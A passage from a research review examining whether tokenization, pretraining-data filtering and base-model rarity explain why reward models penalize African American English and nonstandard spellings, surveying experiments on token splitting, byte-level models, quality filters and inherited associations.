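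where W is 1 for candidates inside the vocabulary and 0 for those outside. The term b × rank captures the gradual decline as candidates become rarer. Whatever sudden jump remains at the cutoff is ψ, the effect of having a token of one's own. The method assumes that, without such an effect, log-probability would change smoothly with rank.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, against −10.60 for strings just outside. The difference, ψ, was 2.88 nats, so having its own token made a string more than 17 times as probable. The effect was 2.51 nats with WordPiece, another way of building a vocabulary. It was smaller in larger models, at about 1 nat (a factor of 2.7) with 850 million parameters.

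More training does not seem to remove the effect. An untrained model starts with an effect of at least the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10 nats for 32,000 tokens. In the small model, the effect dropped sharply within the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps and then slowly grew again. The models with 340 million and 850 million parameters had similar effects, and neither effect declined over training.

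These results are the best evidence that splitting by itself makes a spelling less probable to a language model. But all the models were small and trained mainly on English, whereas reward models usually have billions of parameters. The effect shrank between 57 million and 340 million parameters but hardly changed in larger models, so its size in a reward model's base model is unknown. The estimate is also for strings near the cutoff, and a rare respelling lies far beyond it. Lesci and colleagues think the result may extend further, because log-probability was almost flat across the ranks they examined.

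In the invented example, if the effect were 1 nat, it would account for a third of the 3-nat gap between "building" and "buildin'". The other 2 nats would come from the respelling being rarer or from the model having learned it badly.

### From token count to reward: word representations

A scalar-head reward model computes its score from the hidden representation, not from the probability of the response, so a lower probability does not by itself mean a lower reward. Splitting can affect the score only if the network represents a word less well when it is split into more tokens.

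Language models handle unfamiliar token splits surprisingly well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) split ordinary text into tokens at random places, and instruction-trained models kept up to 93.4% of their original performance across 20 benchmarks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) applies the same kind of test outside English and finds that this tolerance varies by language. But Zheng and colleagues also found that models responded to the re-split text as if it contained misspellings, and base models then made mistakes of their own. If reward models respond the same way, a correctly spelled word split in an unusual way could lose reward as though it were a typo.

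Comparing whole languages seems to offer stronger evidence of harm. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on questions in five subjects and found that, in all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. After correction for multiple testing, it reports 12 significant results, with losses of 8 to 18.5 percentage points for each additional token per word. At that rate, the gap of 0.07 tokens per word for AAE tweets would lower accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

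Even this modest figure is probably too high, because languages with heavy splitting also have less training text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tries to separate these two factors. It locates a direction in models' hidden representations that corresponds to behaving like an assistant, and measures how closely each language's version matches the English one. Languages with more tokens per character matched less closely (correlation −0.875). But a language's share of web text still predicted how closely it matched after the paper controlled for token count, so splitting does not fully explain the weaker matches.

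In a cleaner comparison, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, starting point and data sources, but different tokenizers. They then tested the models on simple questions that nearly all of them could answer, and on versions that native speakers had altered with typing errors and other realistic changes. Some models handled the changes much better than others. One of these used TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer that looks ahead before choosing a split. The tokenizer therefore affects how well a model handles misspelling, though perhaps not through token count alone. All the models trained on about 100 billion tokens, so those with tokenizers that split text into fewer tokens also saw more text.

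None of these experiments used a reward model. The nearest thing to a test comes from Razin and colleagues, who worked out how one training step changes the reward of a response that isn't in the training pair. For a scalar head on a fixed network, the change is proportional to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where each h is the hidden representation of a response and the dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The tokens themselves do not appear. If the network gives the respelled answer nearly the same representation as the standard one, the rewards will move together, whatever the token counts. In a small controlled experiment, scalar-head models trained on one set of answers ranked paraphrases of them with perfect accuracy. But the paraphrases used ordinary words that the network already represented well, which is exactly what is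 in doubt for a respelling.

### Length

Extra tokens also make a response longer in tokens, even if the number of words is the same. Length lowers the probability a language model assigns to a response, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one. The untrained models that Schaeffer and Koyejo examined favoured whichever multiple-choice answer had the fewest tokens. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the effect they measured may help explain why trained language models tend to produce outputs that are too short.

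A scalar-head reward model gives the whole answer one score instead of adding up a value for each token, so extra tokens could raise or lower the score. If the preference data trained the model to favor longer answers, and it responds to length in tokens, then respelling an answer so that it splits into more tokens would raise its score. The effect should be small for dialects, since fourteen extra tokens in a 200-word answer is an increase of about 5%. It could matter more for heavily split languages, where a long conversation may no longer fit into the model's input. Testing this on a reward model would require varying the token count while keeping the text the same, which neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle did in their reward experiments.

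### Summed log-ratios

Token counts enter most directly into the log-ratio reward. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) expresses this reward as a sum over tokens:

r = β × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)

Each ℓ is the logarithm of a token's probability after preference training divided by its probability before. Suppose, for illustration, that training lowers the probability of every token in both spellings by 20%, making each ℓ −0.22. "Building" has one such term and "buildin'" has three, so with β at 0.1 the standard form loses 0.022 in reward and the respelling loses 0.067. Ten such words would produce a reward gap of about 0.45. Splitting can also magnify a gain, since the respelled answer would gain more if training raised every token's probability by the same proportion.

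The drop in probability that Lesci and colleagues measured for split words would mostly cancel out here if it is about the same before and after preference training. With no cancellation and β at 0.1, 14 split words at 1 nat each would lower an answer's reward by 1.4 points.

The uneven effect of training on different tokens doesn't cancel, and Razin and colleagues blame it for the trouble that log-ratio models have with rewording. "Building" and "build" are different tokens, so a training step that rewards an answer containing "building" might do nothing for the same answer with "buildin'", or even lower its reward. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes similar unevenness in another kind of reward model, which scores every token separately. In two sample texts, that model gave high rewards to only some of the letters in words such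 as "Truths" and "meditation".

Razin and colleagues did test their prediction on reward models. In the controlled experiment where scalar-head models ranked every paraphrase correctly, log-ratio models got only about 2% right, despite perfect accuracy on the original wording. The results on realistic data were mixed:

| Training data | Type | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy after a change of wording |
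|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Scalar head | 75% | 67% |
| General chat | Log-ratio | 65% | 60% |
| Mathematics | Scalar head | 97% | 99% |
| Mathematics | Log-ratio | 97% | 52% |

On a different set of mathematics problems, the log-ratio models' accuracy fell almost to chance. In general chat, they were less accurate than the scalar-head models throughout, but paraphrases and translations lowered their accuracy by fewer points. These changes alter which tokens a response contains. Respelling usually also increases the number of tokens, and the effect of that increase remains untested.

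The theory also predicts that rewards for respelled text will be erratic rather than consistently lower. This fits Mire and colleagues' results on human-written AAE, where log-ratio models had the strongest preferences in both directions.

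## Does the gap go away when the tokenizer is bypassed?

If splitting causes the penalty on nonstandard writing, a model that reads standard and nonstandard text in equally small pieces should treat the two more alike. Researchers have tested this by feeding existing models text one character at a time, and by training new models on very short tokens or single bytes. These tests measured how well language models answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about how reward models score responses.

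### Reading AAE one character at a time

Elle tested nine instruction-tuned language models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The models answered the same reasoning problems that Elle used to test reward models, in standard English and in AAE, and received each version both as normal tokens and as single characters. A tokenizer's vocabulary includes single characters, so a researcher can feed in "building" as eight one-letter tokens even if the model normally receives it as one. AAE words then no longer break into more pieces than standard words of the same length, so a gap caused by how words are split when the model reads them should shrink.

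The accuracy gap did not consistently shrink when the models read single characters instead of normal tokens. It widened in five of the nine models and narrowed in four, and neither of two statistical tests detected an overall change. In Elle's main benchmark, which used normal tokens and a partly different set of models, accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower on AAE problems.

Elle also measured entropy, which is low when the model strongly expects one next token and high when many seem possible. Average entropy while reading the problem was higher for the AAE version in 93.0% of pairs, whether the text was split into normal tokens or characters. The entropy gap when the model gives its answer did not change either.

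Elle is inconsistent about whether reading characters narrowed the input gap. According to the introduction it did, but according to the abstract and the results section it did not. The 93% figure can't settle this, because it measures how often AAE had the higher entropy, not by how much. Elle shows the sizes only in a plot, with a caption that calls the changes inconsistent, and the appendix on this experiment is three sentences long and contains no numbers. The results section reports that the direction of the gap agreed across the two tokenizations in 92.3% of pairs, but two unrelated measurements that each favour the same direction 93% of the time would already agree in 87% of pairs.

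Elle also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's hidden representation whether the problem was in AAE or standard English. Its accuracy was at least 99% for every model with normal tokens and ranged from 86.4% to 99.6% with characters, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfectly fair model would probably represent the two versions differently, because they contain different words and grammar, so high accuracy isn't in itself evidence of bias.

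The classifier result is still relevant to reward models because a scalar head, like the classifier, uses a weighted sum of the hidden representation. If a classifier can detect AAE there, a scalar head trained on labels that favour standard English could probably learn to use the same information, even if the model received the text as single letters.

### What the character experiment can't rule out

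This experiment could easily have missed an effect of one or two percentage points. With nine models, a sign test reaches the usual level of significance only if at least eight change in the same direction. Each model's gap is also noisy: if a model answers exactly one version of a problem correctly in 15% of 1,200 pairs, its accuracy gap has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The experiment would probably miss an effect as small as the one *The Token Tax* implied for AAE tweets. It is better evidence against the idea that splitting at the time of reading causes the whole gap, because the gap should then have nearly disappeared in all nine models.

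Reading single characters also disrupts the models far more than dialect does. Elle followed the method of Zheng and colleagues, whose three instruction-tuned models kept these average shares of their normal performance:

| Model | Words split at random places | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 62.0% |

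On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that supplies some of Elle's test items, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 66% when its input was split into single characters. That 16-point drop is nearly three times the largest AAE gap in Elle's benchmark. A change of a point or two in the dialect gap is hard to detect when the method lowers accuracy this much.

The models may also have treated the standard text as misspelled. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to repeat words split into unusual tokens, and it gave the right word more than 90% of the time, both before and after instruction tuning. They then asked it to pick the misspelled word from a pair, a real misspelling in normal tokens and the correct spelling in unusual tokens. It was right 48% of the time before instruction tuning and 56% after, close to guessing. In the character experiment, the models may therefore have processed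 both dialects as full of errors, instead of reading each one neutrally.

A model that tolerates unusual splitting in a prompt may not tolerate it in a response. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning wrote garbled text, such as "I aam glade", after a prompt split into single characters. Instruction tuning on conversations fixed this, but only if the training format clearly separated the user's turn from the model's. Their explanation is that an untuned model continues the prompt in what appears to be its style, including the errors, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like. Learning to answer fluently may not help a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them.

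The most important limit of Elle's experiment is that all nine models had learned from normally tokenized text. Suppose a model learned little about "buildin'" because it only ever saw the word in pieces that also occur in many other words. That weakness would be stored in the model's weights, and feeding in the letters one by one would not repair it. A gap that remains when the tokenizer is bypassed could therefore come from rarity in the training text, from tokenization during training, or from both. Elle attributes the remaining gap to the model's learned parameters "rather than the tokenizer at inference time", which is correct but doesn't explain why the parameters ended up that way. Elle acknowledges that finding out would require training models. Lesci and colleagues did train models from scratch, but they measured the probability of strings and not the effect on dialect.

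### Separating a typo from its extra tokens

A typo usually changes both a word's spelling and its number of tokens. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) separated the two with a control that would also work on a reward model. They gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word being defined, in this case "cygnet". In one version, a typo turned "young" into "youneg", which split into "you" and "neg". The control kept the correct spelling but split the word into the same number of tokens, "y" and "oung".

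The researchers then found a small number of neurons, the individual units in the network, that were clearly more active for the typo than for either the normal text or the control. So the networks respond to the misspelling itself and not only to the extra tokens, even though Llama 3.1 could not identify the misspelled word when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to.

Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on definitions with one typo, and slightly more, from 100% to 84%, on definitions without typos. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on either. The typo-responsive neurons therefore seem to help recognize words in general, rather than act as a dedicated typo detector that a reward model could use to penalize misspelled text.

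### Training with smaller vocabularies

Training new models with different tokenizers avoids the main limit of the character experiment. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) trained small models that differed only in their tokenizer settings. The models have 110 million parameters and use the BERT design, which is better suited to classifying text than generating it. All use byte-pair encoding, with vocabularies ranging from 500 to 128,000 tokens. The typo "teh" takes three tokens with the 500-token vocabulary and one with the 64,000-token vocabulary.

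The researchers tested the models on four tasks about meaning, such as deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. They also made a version of each task with simulated typos, and another in which rules converted the text into one of the five varieties of English that Elle used. The last two columns show the losses relative to the score on the original text.

| Vocabulary | Original | With typos | In dialect | Loss from typos | Loss from dialect |
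|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 14.0 | 1.8 |

The smallest vocabulary, which splits text into the smallest pieces, halved the loss from typos compared with the largest. The loss from dialect was about two points with every vocabulary. The model with a 500-token vocabulary scored lowest on dialect text only because it also scored lowest on the original text.

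This is probably because the dialect rules mostly change grammar. In one example, "How do I hire an ethical hacker?" becomes "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", and every word keeps its usual spelling. The result may not hold for phonetic respellings such as "buildin'", which a tokenizer treats more like typos. The models are also far smaller than a modern reward model, and Wegmann and colleagues trained only one per setting, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

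Giving nonstandard spellings their own tokens did not help either. Wegmann and colleagues built one tokenizer from tweets and another from Wikipedia, then trained models with each on the same mixed text. The Twitter tokenizer has a single token for "lmao", which the Wikipedia one splits into three. Yet models using the Twitter tokenizer scored only 0.4 points higher on text with typos, and 0.6 points lower on dialect.

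Models with smaller vocabularies do worse on tasks where the form of the text matters. Wegmann and colleagues tested five such tasks, including identifying a text's dialect and deciding whether two texts have the same author. The average score rose from 61.9 with a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens to 63.6 with one of 64,000. A reward model has to judge both meaning and form, so a tokenizer that makes it less sensitive to spelling could also make it slightly worse at judging style.

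### Byte-level models

Byte-level models go further and replace the learned vocabulary of word pieces with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter is one byte. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenizers, and one of them reads bytes, using the tokenizer of an earlier model, ByT5. The table compares that model with the average of all 14. Each figure is the share of normal accuracy lost when native speakers altered the questions.

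| Change to the question | Byte-level model | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| English spelling errors | 6% | 14% |
| Historical English spellings | 6% | 20% |
| English letters repeated for emphasis | 11% | 21% |
| English typos | 17% | 15% |
| English keyboard errors | 19% | 18% |
| Colloquial English | 15% | 16% |
| Farsi dialects | 29% | 30% |
| Turkish dialects | 15% | 15% |
| Italian dialects | 15% | 12% |
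| Romanized Chinese | 46% | 60% |
| Romanized Farsi | 61% | 55% |

The byte-level model coped much better than average with spelling errors and old spellings, but not with dialect or colloquial language. The dialect result agrees with that of Wegmann and colleagues, and is stronger evidence because people wrote these dialect versions, with speakers of ten regional varieties contributing to the Farsi ones. The two studies disagree about typos, since Wegmann and colleagues found no advantage for the byte-level model there. The test has only 40 basic questions in each language, so small differences in the table could be chance.

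Since every model read the same number of tokens, the byte-level model trained on only 100 gigabytes of text, while the others trained on 216 to 477. This smaller amount of text might have made it worse at unusual text and hidden some of the benefit of bytes. But when Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, the pattern of results stayed the same.

Having many tokens per word did not make models less robust. The byte-level model uses 4.4 tokens per English word, more than any of the others, yet it was one of the more robust models overall. Across all 14 models, Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between tokens per word and performance on their test. An error can also cause a wrong answer without adding tokens. When they changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six models switched to a wrong answer, although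 both words are single tokens in the vocabularies.

Reading bytes can make other tasks harder. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) tests a byte-level model and a 7.5-billion-parameter byte-pair encoding (BPE) model on a text-manipulation benchmark. The byte-level model spelled words correctly 97% of the time, against 92% for the BPE model, and spelled them backwards correctly 92% of the time, against 81%. But it correctly replaced one word with another in only 21% of cases, against 38% for the BPE model.

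Neither Altıntaş and colleagues nor Wegmann and colleagues trained a reward model, so the effect of byte-level input on the reward gap is unknown. In a log-ratio reward model, it would give "building" and "buildin'" the same number of terms. But it would not change the preference labels, so a reward model could process "buildin'" correctly and still learn to score it lower.

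## How could rarity in pretraining text become a lower reward?

A reward model may process every letter of "buildin'" and still start from a language model that was trained on few examples of the word. Pretraining could lower the reward in three steps. First, developers' quality filters remove some varieties of English from web text more than others. The base model then predicts the more heavily filtered varieties less well. Finally, the reward model, which starts from the base model's weights, scores those varieties lower. There is good evidence that AAE is rare in pretraining text and that base models predict it poorly, but the evidence that poor prediction leads to lower reward is indirect and partly contradictory.

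### Which writing survives the filters?

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, which contain a lot of spam, repeated boilerplate and pornography. *AboutMe* (2024) describes the main tools developers use to clean it. Some are classifiers that score pages by their similarity to reference texts such as Wikipedia and books. Others apply simple rules about things like word length, repetition and the frequency of common English words. Language-identification programs remove pages that don't seem to be in English. Any of these could remove nonstandard writing, since heavily respelled text looks less like Wikipedia and contains fewer common words in their usual form.

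Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, with a doubling of local home values raising a newspaper's average score by one percentage point. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained 14% of the variation in scores.

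Topic mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which suggests that the filter works against conversational writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, so the filter wasn't a good measure of accuracy either. Gururangan and colleagues did not measure dialect, so their results show a social bias in the filter but not how much AAE it would remove.

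Filters of this type are still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for example, keeps only the top-scoring 10% of web text in each language. A classifier's scores can also depend on incidental features of its training examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier that used instruction data as its examples of good text gave higher scores to shorter texts. The GPT-3 filter favoured longer articles, adding 9 points when an article's length doubled. A classifier could learn to favour standard spelling in the same way.

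In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted AAE documents in 12 pretraining collections, using the same tweet-trained classifier as Mire and colleagues. The table gives the share of documents for which AAE was the most likely label.

| Collection | Selection | Share labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light filtering | 0.18% |
| C4, before blocklist | No removal of blocked words | 0.11% |
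| C4 | Removes pages with blocked words | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | General web filters | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | Several sources, mostly web text | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational pages only | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the blocklist, which removed 37% of the documents labelled AAE but only about 8% of all documents. The share of AAE in FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of that in FineWeb, but selecting educational pages would remove most informal writing in any dialect.

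Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters on web pages that the classifier labelled AAE with at least 80% confidence. Thirteen of the filters scored these pages lower than pages in the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference for good text, so a filter based on Wikipedia doesn't necessarily score AAE lower.

However, the labels are unreliable. Three AAE speakers read a sample of the C4 documents and found AAE features in only 31% of those labeled AAE with 80% to 90% confidence, and in 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Some of the 13 filters may therefore have been giving low scores to junk text like this rather than to dialect. Because of these errors, the table probably also overstates the share of documents that are mainly in AAE, though it misses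 AAE passages inside longer standard documents.

Filtering is only one reason for the shortage. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of spoken AAE higher than AAE tweets or hip-hop lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### What rarity does to the base model

Elle measured how well nine base models of 1 to 12 billion parameters predicted reasoning problems in AAE and in standard English. Every model had higher average surprisal on the AAE versions, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token, with a mean of 0.56. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, a typical AAE problem has a perplexity about 75% higher. Token splitting is unlikely to explain the gap, because extra tokens usually lower the average surprisal per token.

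The gap is large and consistent, but it doesn't prove that rarity is the cause. Elle trained no models and did not count how often the AAE forms occur in pretraining text. People also rarely write programming exercises in AAE, so a model could predict these problems poorly even if it predicts everyday AAE fairly well.

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, connects poor prediction more directly with filtering. It compared filter scores for example sentences with a language model's surprisal per byte, term by term. Terms with lower quality scores had higher surprisal, but toxicity scores had no significant relation to surprisal. The paper suggests that quality filters may be keeping the slang out of training data, although its explanation reverses the direction of the effect at one point. The correlation could also arise without any filtering, if informal sentences are both harder to predict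 and less like a filter's reference text.

Elle's other test was about learning. When a language model trains on a document, the gradient is the set of adjustments that would make the document more probable. Elle computed the gradient for each problem in both dialects and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The second column of numbers gives the median perplexity relative to standard English, across a larger group of models.

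| Text compared with a standard problem | Gradient similarity | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A different standard problem | 0.57 | n/a |
| Same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Same problem, 5% extra characters | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| Same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| Same problem in AAE | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| Same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 | 0.92 |

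The AAE and standard versions of one problem produced less similar gradients than two unrelated standard problems. Elle concludes that models find dialect versions harder to learn from than unrelated standard text. That seems too strong, because alternating capitals had the least similar gradients of all but a relative perplexity below 1, so low similarity does not simply indicate difficulty. A better interpretation is that these gradients depend more on a text's form than on its meaning. This implies that pretraining on standard English may do little to improve a model's predictions of AAE, which would make the shortage of AAE text matter more.

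Models don't always perform worse on text that is harder to predict. Deleting 15% of characters made the problems harder to predict than rewriting them in AAE did. But instruction-trained models lost 3.09 percentage points of accuracy on the AAE versions, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points on versions with altered characters or in other languages. If surprisal alone determined the loss, deleting characters would have reduced accuracy more than rewriting in AAE did.

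### Do frequent words earn higher rewards?

A reward model's scalar head takes as input the same hidden representation that the base model's output layer used to calculate token probabilities. The head can therefore learn to score predictable text higher, as researchers have also reported of LLM judges. Training encourages this if the chosen answers in the preference data tend to be more predictable than the rejected ones. If they don't, a spelling the model learned poorly could make scores erratic without lowering them on average.

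The most direct test is by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten leading reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and tested whether words more common in English received higher scores.

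Common words tend to be more positive than rare ones, which could explain why they score higher as the "best" thing. So the researchers repeated the analysis, controlling for each word's emotional value. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive effect of frequency.

| Prompt | Without the control | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
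| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Without the control for sentiment, frequent words receive higher rewards in most models. With it, the effect remains in most models only for the "worst" prompt. Christian and colleagues call this a "mere-exposure effect", after the human tendency to like familiar things, and suggest that it comes from the base model. The result for "worst" supports this explanation, since positive meaning shouldn't help a word there. But for "best", the control reduces the number of models showing the effect from ten to two, which suggests that much of the original effect came from sentiment.

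The experiment also compared different words, not different spellings of one word. A word's frequency can correlate with other properties, such as how concrete or general it is, and a general word may be a better answer. Rare words can also score very well. For example, "sonder", a word coined in 2012, was among one model's top answers. Because each answer was a single token, the test left out most rare respellings. A fairer test would compare pairs such as "going" and "goin" and use their frequencies to predict the reward gap.

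### How much preference training does it take to remove a base model's influence?

Preference training might remove a bias that the base model starts with. Christian and colleagues studied this in 2026 using words from two psychological categories of values: agency, which includes "freedom" and "success", and communion, which includes "love" and "family". When ranking good things across 54 prompts similar to the one above, reward models built on Meta's Llama placed agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma models placed communion words higher. The differences were small to medium (d between 0.40 and 0.43). The original language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way before any preference training.

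The researchers then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. The difference between the two was largest at the start. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, training on about 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

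Two reward models from other developers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed greatly after more than 630,000 training pairs. Those models kept the base model's output layer, and their training included an extra term to preserve its ability to generate text. That term may have preserved the bias too, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would leave a difference after so much data. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. This might make inherited biases last longer than full training would.

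This study tested values, not spelling. It shows that a base model can influence rewards after identical preference training, but not that a reward model inherits a penalty for rare spellings. Changing the base model while holding the labels fixed could also test spelling.

Spelling biases may last longer than value biases. Words such as "love" and "freedom" are common, so 100,000 preference pairs contain many examples that can adjust their scores. If a spelling hardly occurs in those pairs, training adjusts its score only indirectly, through its resemblance to other text. But if annotators often choose neat answers over careless ones, training could teach a reward model to penalize unusual spelling in general, regardless of the base model.

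### Evidence that rarity is not enough

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found a bias that came mainly from preference training. They put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers. They trained reward models from seven base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on several preference datasets. One dataset contained replies to requests for legal advice on Reddit, and upvotes determined which reply counted as better. A Llama 2 reward model trained on this dataset scored the answer starting "I am a woman." above the same answer without a prefix in 98.8% of cases.

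Before training, the base models had different biases. When Kumar and colleagues asked them which of two answers was better, one favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic." and another did the reverse. After training on Reddit data, nearly all favoured the same statements, including "woman" over "man". Reward models trained on Reddit replies scored the plain answer lowest, while those trained on Anthropic's preference data, where a language model wrote the answers, usually scored it highest.

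These statements contain only common words in standard spelling, so rarity was not a factor. The comparison before and after training is also imperfect, because the untrained models answered a question while the trained ones produced a score. Still, the result shows that preference data can override a base model's initial tendencies. This is compatible with the persistent value biases that Christian and colleagues found if the effect of preference training depends on how strongly and consistently the data favours one side.

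Elle reports other evidence against a simple rarity penalty. Ten reward models scored individual tokens as answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. Some tokens occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Averaged over all dialects, every model scored the dialect-only tokens higher, by a mean of 0.55 points (average d = 0.27). The effect was clearest for Singaporean English (d = 0.40) and nearly absent for Indian English (d = 0.03).

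This rules out a uniform penalty on dialect tokens, but it is weak evidence about spelling. "Calculate" is a poor answer to the question, and many of the standard-only tokens come from mathematics and programming problems, so the two groups differ in meaning as well as dialect. A string like "wanna" also has its own token because it is common. A reward model could score it highly and still penalize "buildin'", which is rarer and split into pieces.

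Rarity also makes it hard to explain why the prompt-side gap had opposite signs in Ai2's two 8-billion-parameter reward models, since both were built on the same pretrained Llama model. A 70-billion-parameter model from Ai2 had a gap of only 0.03. But the training loss leaves prompt-side gaps partly arbitrary, so they are weak evidence about how the models would score AAE responses.

### Rarity and association

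From pretraining text, a model can learn who uses a form and in what settings, as well as how often it occurs. "Ain't" is common in songs and fiction, but its associations with informality and low status could still lower the reward of an answer that contains it. Christian and colleagues found a clear case of the same kind in their 2025 token rankings. One model ranked "homosexual" and "homosexuals" near the bottom as answers to the "greatest thing" question, among fragments of program code. They suspect that preference data caused this, because words for minority groups often appear in answers that annotators rejected as harmful.

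The best-known evidence on AAE is a 2024 *Nature* study by Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, described in UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. The researchers gave language models short texts in AAE or standard English and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race. The models associated AAE with negative stereotypes and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted AAE speakers 68.7% of the time and standard English speakers 62.1% of the time. When asked about Black people directly, the same models gave mostly positive descriptions.

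The researchers found biases against Appalachian and Indian English that were similar to the bias against AAE but weaker. The strength of these biases does not match how hard the varieties are to predict. In Elle's rule-based texts, perplexity was about four times the standard level for Indian English, three times for AAE and twice for Appalachian English. If unfamiliarity caused the stereotypes, the bias against Indian English should have been stronger than the bias against AAE. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different texts and models and the tests on Indian and Appalachian English were preliminary, but it is some of the best available evidence that a variety's association with stereotypes is separate from its rarity.

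Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether preference training changes such associations. For each trait, they calculated

association = average of log [P(trait | AAE text) / P(trait | standard text)]

so a positive value means that the model connects the trait more with AAE. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three methods of preference training, one of which used a separate reward model. None of them changed the overall pattern much. Training on instructions beforehand made the associations still harder to change: the average shift in trait scores fell from 0.175 to 0.053.

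The pattern was less one-sided than in the *Nature* study. Llama 3 associated AAE with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. But when the AAE and standard texts had different meanings, almost every model associated AAE with less prestigious jobs.

Barnhart and colleagues also tried to test the effect of rarity by training a model on more AAE. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 preference examples into AAE and trained Llama 3 on these alone. For texts with matched meaning, trait scores moved toward AAE by 0.157 on average, but ordinary preference data had moved them by 0.175. The overall pattern again remained. This suggests a modest amount of extra exposure doesn't remove the associations, though 75,000 machine-written examples are very few compared with a pretraining corpus, and their AAE may be unnatural.

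The AAE in pretraining data may reinforce stereotypes. Deas and colleagues found that 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAE overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Their three annotators thought 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Most of these seemed machine-written, and some came from companies imitating AAE in advertisements. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is very uncertain because they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Adding more text like this would make AAE less rare but would not necessarily improve what models associate with it.

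### How training can count the same rarity twice

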